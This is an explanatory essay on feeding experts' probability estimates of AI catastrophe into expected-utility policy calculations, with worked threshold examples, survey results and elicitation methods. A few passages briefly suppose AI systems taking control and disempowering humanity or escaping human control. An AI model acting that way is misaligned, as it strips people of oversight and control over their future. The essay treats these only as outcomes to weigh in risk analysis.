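# Using Experts' Probability Estimates of AI Outcomes in Expected-Utility Calculations for Policy

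## What an expected-utility calculation needs from experts

Expected-utility theory is an account of how to choose between options with uncertain results. For each option, you multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products, then choose the option with the highest sum. Government departments do something close to this in cost-benefit analysis, for instance when they decide whether a road-safety rule is worth its cost. They can use records of past accidents for road safety, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes, so anyone doing the same calculation for AI policy has to get the probabilities from people, in practice through surveys and forecasting panels of experts.

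Many such estimates exist. In autumn 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute now runs monthly surveys of AI experts, the public and "superforecasters" (generalists who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments), which it describes in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Individual researchers also give estimates.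 In September 2026, for example, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, and the figure soon reached general readers through articles such as the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

Experts' probability estimates are for events of different sizes. Unless a study defines it otherwise, an AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

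### Options, outcomes, utility and probability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the theory with a person who is about to take a long walk and wonders whether to carry an umbrella. She has two options: take it or leave it. Whether it rains is outside her control. Each option together with the weather gives an outcome: she ends up wet, or dry and carrying an umbrella, or dry with her hands free. The utility of an outcome is a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an option A is then

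$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *U(o)* is the utility of an outcome and *P_A(o)* is its probability if she chooses A.

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6 and someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it has a utility of 5 whatever the weather, getting wet has a utility of 0, and walking dry without it has a utility of 10. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so she should take it. The two options would tie if the chance of rain were 0.5, so she only needs a forecast to establish whether the chance is above or below this break-even probability. If one forecaster says 60% and another says 90%, she can ignore the disagreement because both estimates favor taking the umbrella.

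Ranking the outcomes from best to worst would not have been enough to decide whether to take the umbrella. If the utilities were 2 for wet, 4 for encumbered and 8 for free, with the same chance of rain, the ranking would be unchanged, but leaving the umbrella at home would instead have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. The theory therefore requires utilities that measure how much better one outcome is than another.

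Utility also differs from money, though people often use money to approximate it. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a 50% chance at 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to do so, because an extra ducat adds less utility for someone who already has many. Adding up dollars as if they were utility ignores this, as the example below does for simplicity.

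That leaves the probabilities. On the frequentist view a probability is a fact about how often something happens in a long series of cases, which works well for dice and car accidents and gives nothing at all for an event without precedent. On the other view it is a subjective probability: a number from 0 to 1 expressing how confident a person is in a claim, whether or not any frequency stands behind it. A survey answer of "5%" is a subjective probability. It isn't automatically arbitrary. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), who reviewed 67 published estimates for *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, note that a person who holds such a probability has to set out reasons for it, which others can then challenge. The formula accepts either kind of probability. It will also accept a bad guess, and nothing in the arithmetic will flag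 it. (Whether one number can represent an expert's opinion at all is a separate argument, and some decision theorists prefer a range.)

### The dispute over survey probabilities

Grace and colleagues call the guesses of the AI researchers they surveyed "one important source of evidence", because researchers know the technology and how it has progressed. They also caution that these researchers are not trained forecasters and that their answers are not a reliable guide to the truth. Some people go further than Grace and colleagues and treat survey probabilities as the best input that policy can get on this subject.

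In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on current estimates of extinction risk from AI. They consider these estimates guesses, because forecasters have neither a set of similar past events to count nor a tested theory to calculate from. They add that no track record can show whose guess is better, and that a state owes the public a justification that a guess cannot supply. They accept that one-off events can have probabilities, and they don't mind researchers forecasting extinction or companies using the results.

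Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people who refuse to give a number still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and a reader cannot tell whether "negligible" means one in a thousand or one in a billion. Hickman is right, but her argument is a defence of stating probabilities clearly, and a clearly stated probability can still be far too inaccurate to use in an expected-utility calculation. How accurate it has to be depends on how it will be used.

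### Three uses of a probability

In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) distinguish three uses of probability claims. People use them to predict a catastrophe and work out the expected costs and benefits of preventing it, to rank risks against each other, and to coordinate groups that need a shared figure.

Coordination requires the least from experts. The parties only have to agree on a number, or on an upper or lower bound, closely enough to continue their work. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that once a set of probabilities is published, people can say whether they are more or less worried than the forecasters and explain why, even if the forecasters turn out to be wrong. *High-stakes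 uncertainty warrants caution and research* also needs only a bound. It argues that "even a 1% chance" of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive warrants urgent research and precaution. That conclusion would be the same if the true figure were 20%.

Even for this use, a probability estimate may not help people coordinate much if they interpret it in opposite ways. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They thought 15% was about a thousand times too high for that label.

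Ranking risks only requires experts' estimates to be in the right order. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts compared 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 (something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses). If all those estimates were five times too high, dividing them by five would leave the ranking unchanged.

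An expected-cost calculation is more sensitive to errors in probability than a ranking is. The probability multiplies the loss, so a fivefold error in the probability produces a fivefold error in the expected benefit of preventing the loss, while the cost of the policy stays the same. An error that would leave a ranking unchanged can therefore make a restriction look worthwhile when it is a waste of money. For this reason, Rowe and Beard hold that costing requires the most accuracy of the three uses, and they warn against reusing estimates made for other purposes. Someone may publish an estimate to draw attention to a problem, justify further research, or set a discount rate in an economic model. The estimate may be accurate enough for that purpose, but someone else may then find it in the literature and use it to allocate a budget.

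### Three options and their thresholds

An example makes the demand for accuracy concrete. Every figure in it is an invention, chosen to keep the sums easy.

An AI-caused catastrophe would kill 34 million people in one country. (That is far below the 10% of humanity in the usual definition of an AI catastrophe.) The government values each death prevented at $10 million, which makes the loss $340 trillion. It can do one of three things:

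- nothing new;
- run a safety programme that costs $20 billion and has a risk reduction share of 10%;
- impose a restriction on AI development that costs $2 trillion and has a risk reduction share of 30%.

The risk reduction share is the fraction of the existing risk that a policy removes. A share of 10% reduces a 1% risk to 0.9%.

The $10 million is a "value of a statistical life", the total that a large group of people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying that together prevent one death on average. Real figures are similar. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in its March 2026 update, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The $340 trillion is used only to weigh the deaths against the cost of a policy, and no country could actually pay it.

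Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe if the government does nothing new. Each option then has an expected total cost, made up of the policy's price and the expected loss that remains. Since every entry is a cost, the option with the lowest total has the highest expected utility. In trillions of dollars:

| Option | Expected total cost | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
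| Nothing new | 340*p* | **0.03** | 3.40 | 17.00 |
| Safety programme | 306*p* + 0.02 | 0.05 | **3.08** | 15.32 |
| Restriction | 238*p* + 2 | 2.02 | 4.38 | **13.90** |

The best option, in bold, changes twice as the risk rises. To find the first crossing, compare the programme with doing nothing. It prevents 10% of an expected loss of 340*p*, or 34*p*, and costs 0.02. The two are equal when

$$p = \frac{0.02}{34} \approx 0.00059$$

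or about 0.059%. Below that, the government should do nothing new.

The second crossing is easier to get wrong. The restriction prevents 102*p* and costs 2, so it beats doing nothing once *p* passes 2/102, about 1.96%. But at 1.96% the programme is already well ahead of doing nothing, and the restriction has to beat the programme. Moving from the programme to the restriction costs an extra 1.98 and prevents an extra 68*p*, which gives

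$$p = \frac{1.98}{68} \approx 0.029$$

or about 2.9%. A government that compared the restriction only with doing nothing would choose it at a risk of 2.5%, where the programme is better by about $280 billion in expectation.

So doing nothing is best below a risk of about 0.059%, the programme between that and about 2.9%, and the restriction above 2.9%. The upper threshold is nearly fifty times the lower one, so experts can disagree by a factor of ten, say 0.2% against 2%, and the programme is best whichever of them is right. If they say 2% and 4%, the best option depends on who is right. The calculation needs estimates accurate enough to place the risk on the correct side of each threshold, which can be easy or impossible depending on where the estimates lie.

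Published estimates can differ enough to change the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. These figures do not belong in the table, because extinction by 2100 is a different event from the one in the example. But a government that used them anyway would impose the restriction if it took the AI experts' figure and run the programme if it took the superforecasters'.

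The thresholds also depend on the other inputs. If a life is valued at $14.2 million, the Department of Transportation's figure, the loss grows to about $483 trillion and the thresholds fall to about 0.041% and 2.05%. AI experts have no special authority on the value of a life, which is a value judgment, and the price of each policy is a matter for economists. AI experts can contribute the probability *p* and some idea of the risk reduction share. The extinction question that Grace and colleagues asked researchers covers only the probability.

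It also has no end date, which is a problem because *p* must cover the period in which the policy acts. If the restriction and its effects last ten years, the relevant risk is the risk in those ten years, assuming everyone keeps taking their current precautions. Beard and colleagues read existing estimates in roughly this "business as usual" way, and suspect that it overstates the risk, since people may well do more later. Suppose an expert gives 5% by 2100. With that figure, the calculation favours the restriction. If the risk is spread evenly over the years from 2026, it is about 0.7% for a single decade, and the calculation favours the programme instead. But the risk may not be spread evenly, so a government that wants the risk for ten years should ask experts about those ten years.

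## Asking about the outcome and the policy effect that matter

The three-option example gave the share of risk each policy would remove. Real surveys rarely include this figure. Most ask experts only how likely a catastrophe is, and the answers don't show how much a policy would change that likelihood. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% and thinks a proposed licensing law would not change it. Another puts it at 1% and thinks the law would halve it. Only the second expert has a reason to support the law, even though she thinks catastrophe is much less likely.

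The calculation needs two probabilities: the risk if the government does not adopt the policy, *p*₀, and the risk if it does, *p*₁. Let *L* be the loss in a catastrophe, *C* the cost of running the policy and *B* the value of any AI benefits that the policy delays or prevents. The expected net benefit of the policy is

$$(p_0 - p_1)\,L - C - B$$

The difference *p*₀ − *p*₁ is the policy effect, and dividing it by *p*₀ gives the risk reduction share. A typical survey question mentions no policy, so each respondent has to guess whether governments will adopt one. If she gives that a probability *q*, her answer is a blend:

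$$p = q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0$$

Nobody can recover three unknowns from that one number. Surveys rarely ask for *p*₀ and *p*₁ separately, and even more rarely for *q* or *B*. They usually leave *L* unspecified too, since an event that kills "more than 10%" of humanity could kill anywhere from 800 million people to everyone.

### Outcome, horizon and condition

The event experts are asked about has to be the same event whose loss goes into the calculation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the experts' median was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Someone who multiplied the 62% by the catastrophe's 800 million deaths would overstate the expected loss at least twelvefold.

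The threshold in that question also combines two very different losses. At $10 million per death, 50 deaths are worth $500 million, which is 200 times less than $100 billion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* similarly counts a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or an authoritarian lock-in as equally "catastrophic", though it notes in a footnote that lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths. Such a mixed event has no single *L* to multiply by its probability.

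AI could also disempower humanity without causing extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about AI. It defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that held the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. If AI systems took control and billions of people lived on without a say in their future, that would count as disempowerment in the survey by Grace and colleagues but would not meet this definition. A government that wants to prevent such a takeover will get too low a figure from any question about deaths or collapse.

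A policy's effects can outlast the policy, so the forecast horizon may have to be longer than the policy's term. Safety research done this decade could still lower the risk in 2060, whereas a ban on large training runs may have no effect after it ends. In the rapid-progress forecasts, the experts' median estimate of the risk is 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. A policy whose effects ended in 2030 could therefore remove at most about a tenth of the risk through 2100.

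The right probability also depends on the conditions under which a policy imposes costs. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at 10% in his book *The Precipice*. In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he split this figure into a 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century and a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future if it does. The calculation for a policy whose costs begin today has to use the 10%, because the government pays even if no such system ever appears. The 20% is the right input for a law that would take effect, and cost anything, only once someone built such a system.

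### The response that Ord's 10% already includes

Ord's 10% is his best guess after allowing for the efforts he expects people to make. He writes in *The Precipice* that he would have given substantially higher figures if he had assumed business as usual. He compares humanity's situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and expects people to remove one in time.

Removing one of two bullets halves the risk. Ord gives no business-as-usual figure for AI, but if the same halving applied there, the risk would be 20% without the response and 10% with it. Suppose an analyst is assessing a package of safety measures with a risk reduction share of 50%, and the package is exactly the response that Ord expects. She takes his 10% as the risk without the package, halves it, and reports that the package lowers the risk to 5%. But Ord's 10% already includes that reduction, so on these numbers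 the package lowers the risk from 20% to 10%. Because she counts the reduction twice, her estimates of the remaining risk and the package's benefit are both half what they should be. The government might then reject a package that is worth its cost, or adopt it and do nothing more because 5% seems tolerable.

If Ord had thought the package likely but not certain, the correction would be smaller. With a risk reduction share *r*, the blend above becomes *p* = *p*₀(1 − *qr*), so

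$$p_0 = \frac{p}{1 - qr}$$

With *p* = 10%, *r* = 50% and *q* = 0.8, the risk is 16.7% without the package and 8.3% with it. The package therefore reduces the risk by 8.3 percentage points, but the analyst would have reported a reduction of 5.

Business-as-usual estimates lead to the opposite error, overstating the policy's effect. Suppose the risk is 20% if everyone carries on as now, but AI companies and other governments will halve it whatever this government does. A policy that removes 30% of the remaining risk then lowers it by 3 percentage points, but an analyst who starts from 20% will calculate a reduction of 6. She needs to start from the risk she would expect without this policy, given what everyone else will probably do.

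A survey can remove this factor-of-two error by adding one sentence to the question, while most errors in such estimates are harder to remove. The correction is therefore worth making, even if it may seem minor given that Ord says his numbers are only meant to show the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes this caveat.

### LEAP's forecasts under slow and rapid progress

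The largest recent set of forecasts that separates risk by condition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose Wave 9 ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The expert group is broad. Wave 2, in 2025, had answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe in the usual sense, with the 10% of deaths counted against the population at the start of the five years. Respondents answered for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

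| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert gave a 15% probability of a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. Experts attributed a median of 67% of total catastrophic risk to AI with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. A policy calculation should include total risk as well as AI risk, because delaying AI could also delay its help against pandemics.

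The panel also forecast smaller harms. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. With rapid progress, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies turn authoritarian by 2040. Each of these outcomes enters the expected-utility sum separately, with its own probability and loss.

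The catastrophe question doesn't specify what governments do in the meantime, and the panel evidently expected them to act. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some respondents wrote that smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before any event killed a tenth of humanity. So the figures in the table probably include some allowance for future policy, as Ord's estimate does, and the size of that allowance will vary between respondents.

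By 2100 the two scenarios differ by eight points, but it would be a mistake to credit a policy of slowing AI with all eight. Ord points out that cutting emissions lowered the risk from climate change, while discovering that temperatures are less sensitive to emissions than people had feared lowered only the estimate of that risk, because the sensitivity itself had not changed. Rapid AI progress can also be evidence about the world as well as a cause of danger. An expert who imagines very rapid progress by 2030 may infer that companies are racing and regulators are weak, and raise her estimate for those reasons.

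An extreme case with invented numbers shows how far this can go. Suppose the risk by 2100 depends only on how careful developers are: 11% if they are careless and 1% if they are careful. Suppose also that they are careless in 90% of futures with rapid progress and in 10% of futures with slow progress. Then

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{rapid}) = 0.9 \times 11\% + 0.1 \times 1\% = 10\%$$

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{slow}) = 0.1 \times 11\% + 0.9 \times 1\% = 2\%$$

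These match LEAP's medians exactly, yet a law that slowed AI and left developers as careless as before would prevent nothing.

The real situation is probably less extreme. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt, which is a causal claim. But the medians don't show how much of the gap comes from this effect.

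Even if the pace of progress caused the whole 8-point gap in risk between the rapid and slow scenarios, that gap would overstate the effect of a slowdown policy, because a policy only shifts the odds between scenarios. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert in an earlier wave gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, though a commenter disputed that reading of the answers. A law that moved ten percentage points of probability from rapid to slow would lower the risk by 0.10 × 8, or 0.8 percentage points. The law could instead raise the risk if only one country slowed down and less careful developers elsewhere took the lead.

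### The benefits that a slowdown would delay

LEAP's next wave provides some of the inputs to *B*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's forecasts, made from June 16 to July 7, 2026, of AI's benefits under different levels of progress by 2030. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. The median expert also expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress, and economic growth in advanced economies to reach 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades.

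These benefits can be roughly compared with the risk by counting deaths. An AI catastrophe kills at least 800 million people, so a gap of eight percentage points in risk amounts to at least 64 million expected deaths by 2100. The gap in disease deaths is 1.15 million a year in 2050, and if it stayed that wide until 2100, it would total about 57 million. The first total is a minimum and leaves out future generations, while the second is probably too high because the gap would shrink as the diseases recede. Neither gap measures only the causal effect of the speed of AI progress. But a government that counted the risk and ignored the benefits would leave out a term of similar size.

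The value of the extra wealth is harder to settle. In most scenarios, the panel expected average life satisfaction worldwide to rise only from 5.44 on a ten-point scale in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040. On these forecasts, rapid growth adds little to *B* if utility means life satisfaction, but it could add a great deal if utility rises with income.

### Putting the policy in the question

A survey can avoid much of this guesswork by describing the policy and asking for the risk with and without it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, did this with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI had enabled half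 of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if, in that same scenario, AI companies guarded their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

The question holds the AI capability fixed, so the difference between 1.25% and 0.4% is much closer to a policy effect than the gap in LEAP is. The difference is 0.85 percentage points a year, a risk reduction share of 68%. If each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, the safeguards would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year, worth at least $8.5 billion at $10 million per death prevented. Before comparing that benefit with the cost of screening and lost uses of AI, a government would have to multiply it by the probability that AI reaches the assumed capability, because the safeguards would prevent fewer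 deaths without it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also collected two estimates for each risk. Experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% under business as usual and 12% under "pragmatic mitigations". For competition between developers, the figures were 16.6% and 7%. The mitigated scenario specified only that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The researchers kept it short so that experts would not fix on numbers such as a percentage of GDP, and they acknowledge that experts may have pictured different policies. The answers are therefore hard to use in a cost calculation, because they provide *p*₀ and *p*₁ but no definite policy whose cost anyone could look up.

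### Breaking the risk into steps

Some analysts do not ask for the probability of the final disaster at all. They break the path to it into steps, ask experts about each step and multiply. Ord's 50% times 20% is a small example. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the frequency with which someone or something starts a chain of events, times the probability that the chain runs to the end, times the harm. For cyberattacks they split the frequency in two, which gives an expected annual loss of

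$$R = N \times a \times s \times D$$

where *N* is the number of attackers, *a* the attempts each makes per year, *s* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *D* the damage from a success.

In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $5 million in damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, the loss is multiplied by 1.5⁴, to about $506 million. A safeguard that returns only the success rate to its original 2% cuts the loss to about $338 million. The policy effect is the difference, roughly $169 million a year, and a critic who doubts it can say which factor she would change.

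*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest application so far. The researchers modeled nine kinds of attack and used threat data, past cases and expert review to estimate each factor when attackers use little or no AI. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated, for one of the models, how each factor would change if AI reached a given score on two benchmarks of hacking skill. They gave their estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Language models playing the part of experts produced estimates at larger scale. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew a random value from each factor's range and multiplied the values to obtain a spread of possible losses.

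The human experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, as one would expect, since a probability cannot exceed 1. Their estimates also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks became harder, so they agreed least about the most capable systems. The language models gave lower total risks and narrower ranges than the humans. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

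Multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors, which is one reason for caution. If an expert's estimates of four factors may each be off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, some cancel out and the product is typically off by about a factor of four. If she is too pessimistic about AI in general, all four estimates are too high and the product is sixteen times too high.

The steps can depend on each other too. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each of two defences. Multiplying gives a 1% chance of getting past both, but if the same skill defeats both, the true figure is close to 10%. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe Bayesian networks as a way to handle this. These are diagrams in which the probability of each step depends on what happened in earlier ones. They require experts to estimate more probabilities,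 and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated ones.

A large change at one step may lead to a smaller change in the final outcome. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial that found a fivefold boost from language models in laboratory work. They associated that result with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

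Any path that nobody thought of counts as zero in the total. Nuclear engineers could list most of the ways a reactor fails, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the assumption that most failures can be listed fits AI systems poorly, because they work in open-ended settings. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method covers diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to reduce the number of missing paths. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. One team writes detailed scenarios to make the last group smaller. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, then estimate how often each event would happen and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the cycle repeats.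 US terrorism insurance offers a precedent, since insurers have had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. If underwriters expected some AI disaster once in a thousand years at an average loss of $200 billion, it would add $200 million a year to the total expected loss.

The proposal should reduce the bias that comes from counting only past events. Carpenter and colleagues argue that it would also restrain pessimism, because someone who has to price an implausible scenario will give it a low probability. But underwriters have no claims history for AI catastrophes, so their frequencies would be subjective probabilities like anyone else's, and they would still omit events that nobody had imagined.

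Omitting a path to disaster from a model distorts its estimate of a policy's effect less than its estimate of total risk. If a model of engineered epidemics omits every way that AI could escape human control, its estimate of total risk is too low, but its estimate of how much risk DNA screening prevents may still be accurate, because screening would not have stopped those other disasters. That second estimate will be wrong if the policy changes the risk from an omitted path, for example if would-be attackers who cannot order DNA turn to cyberattacks instead.

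## Getting probabilities from experts

Breaking a risk into steps gives experts smaller questions, but someone still has to put a number on each one. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting these numbers from people. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years for a 1990 assessment of five US nuclear plants. The best-known probabilities of AI catastrophe come from a much simpler process, an online questionnaire that each researcher filled in once.

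### From choosing a panel to revising the estimates

An elicitation starts with deciding who counts as an expert. For the survey by Grace and colleagues, the research group AI Impacts wrote to people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* instead accepted anyone with two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. A paper at a machine-learning conference shows that its author understands AI systems, but it is no evidence that the author can predict how governments and armies will use them, which also affects the risk.

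If there is time, the organisers then train the panel. Experts practise on questions with known answers and find out how often the truth falls outside ranges they felt sure of. A short online survey leaves no time for this training, though some respondents need it. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 196 people gave an event a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one. An example would be giving AI a 40% chance of reaching a milestone within ten years and a 30% chance within twenty. Those answers can't both be right, because anything that happens within ten years also happens within twenty.

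The questions also need a trial run. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* tested a draft of its questions on six experts, who thought aloud as they answered, before sending them to its panel. The draft treated a $10 billion loss as catastrophic, but the trial showed that some of the risks already cost more than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the category below it ending at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fit neither category.

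Experts should write down their first estimates, with reasons, before they hear anyone else's. Otherwise the first or most senior speaker can pull everyone towards one number. The experts then compare reasons and revise their estimates in private. The estimates usually move closer together, either because people have learned something or because they dislike standing out. The organisers should keep the first-round answers, because the final ones don't show how much the panel disagreed at first.

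### Five protocols compared

Organisers can skip or rearrange some of these steps. The five common protocols differ mainly in how much the experts interact and in who produces the final number.

| Protocol | What experts learn from each other | Where the final number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot survey | Nothing | The analyst pools the answers |
| Delphi | Anonymous summaries of estimates and reasons, over several rounds | The analyst pools the last round |
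| IDEA | Each other's first estimates, then open discussion | The analyst pools a second set of private estimates |
| SHELF | Each other's estimates, then a workshop with a facilitator | The group agrees on one probability distribution |
| Cooke's method | Usually little | The analyst weights experts by their results on test questions |

A one-shot survey can reach thousands of people cheaply, but if a respondent misreads the question, nobody finds out. Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, gives experts a chance to notice such mistakes. In IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), the organisers ask for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, and then a best guess, so that experts consider both ends before they settle on a number. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the facilitator asks the group what an impartial observer would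 believe after listening to them. This produces one distribution with an agreed justification, which is convenient for a government, but a forceful speaker can dominate the workshop, and a group that is truly split can't agree on a distribution.

The mathematician Roger Cooke's method, which he set out in 1991, is the only one of the five that tests the experts. Each expert answers questions whose answers the analyst knows and she does not. She gives three values for each: one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Her calibration score is

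$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of test questions, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the share of true answers that fell in interval *i*, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share that should have, and χ²₃ is a standard statistical distribution with three degrees of freedom. In words, *C* is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray this far from the expected pattern through bad luck. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, and the expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

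Suppose three invented experts answer 20 test questions and also estimate the probability of a catastrophe:

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 8, 9, 2 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 67% | 1% |
| Ben | 2, 7, 8, 3 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 32% | 4% |
| Carla | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 1% | 20% |

The truth should fall outside an expert's range on about two of the 20 questions. It fell outside Carla's on eight, so her estimate gets almost no weight even though her ranges are the narrowest. The simple average of the three estimates is 8.3%, and the weighted average is about 2.1%. In the earlier example with three policy options, the government would impose the restriction if it used the simple average and run the safety programme if it used the weighted average.

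Whether Carla should lose her influence depends on how relevant the test questions are. Analysts can ask about next year's benchmark scores or investment in data centres, but there are no past AI catastrophes to ask about, and someone overconfident about benchmarks may still be right about catastrophe. The weights also don't always matter much. When Cooke's method was used in 2019 to combine 22 ice-sheet experts' forecasts of sea-level rise, the weighted median for 2050 under strong warming was close to the equally weighted median.

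### Language models in place of experts

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz tried to shorten this by replacing the experts with language models. In their "Scalable Delphi", five copies of a model each play a different specialist, such as a malware analyst, and write an estimate with reasons. Another copy summarises the answers without names, and the five then revise their estimates.

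Nobody can directly check an estimate of an unobservable risk, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested panels of AI models on known figures. They used three published benchmarks that record how often various AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. The researchers hid one success rate at a time, showed a panel the rest and asked for the missing figure. Panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both models from 2025, were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results. When the researchers also hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates became little better than noise, so the panels were evidently using prior information about the agents. The panelists' stated ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

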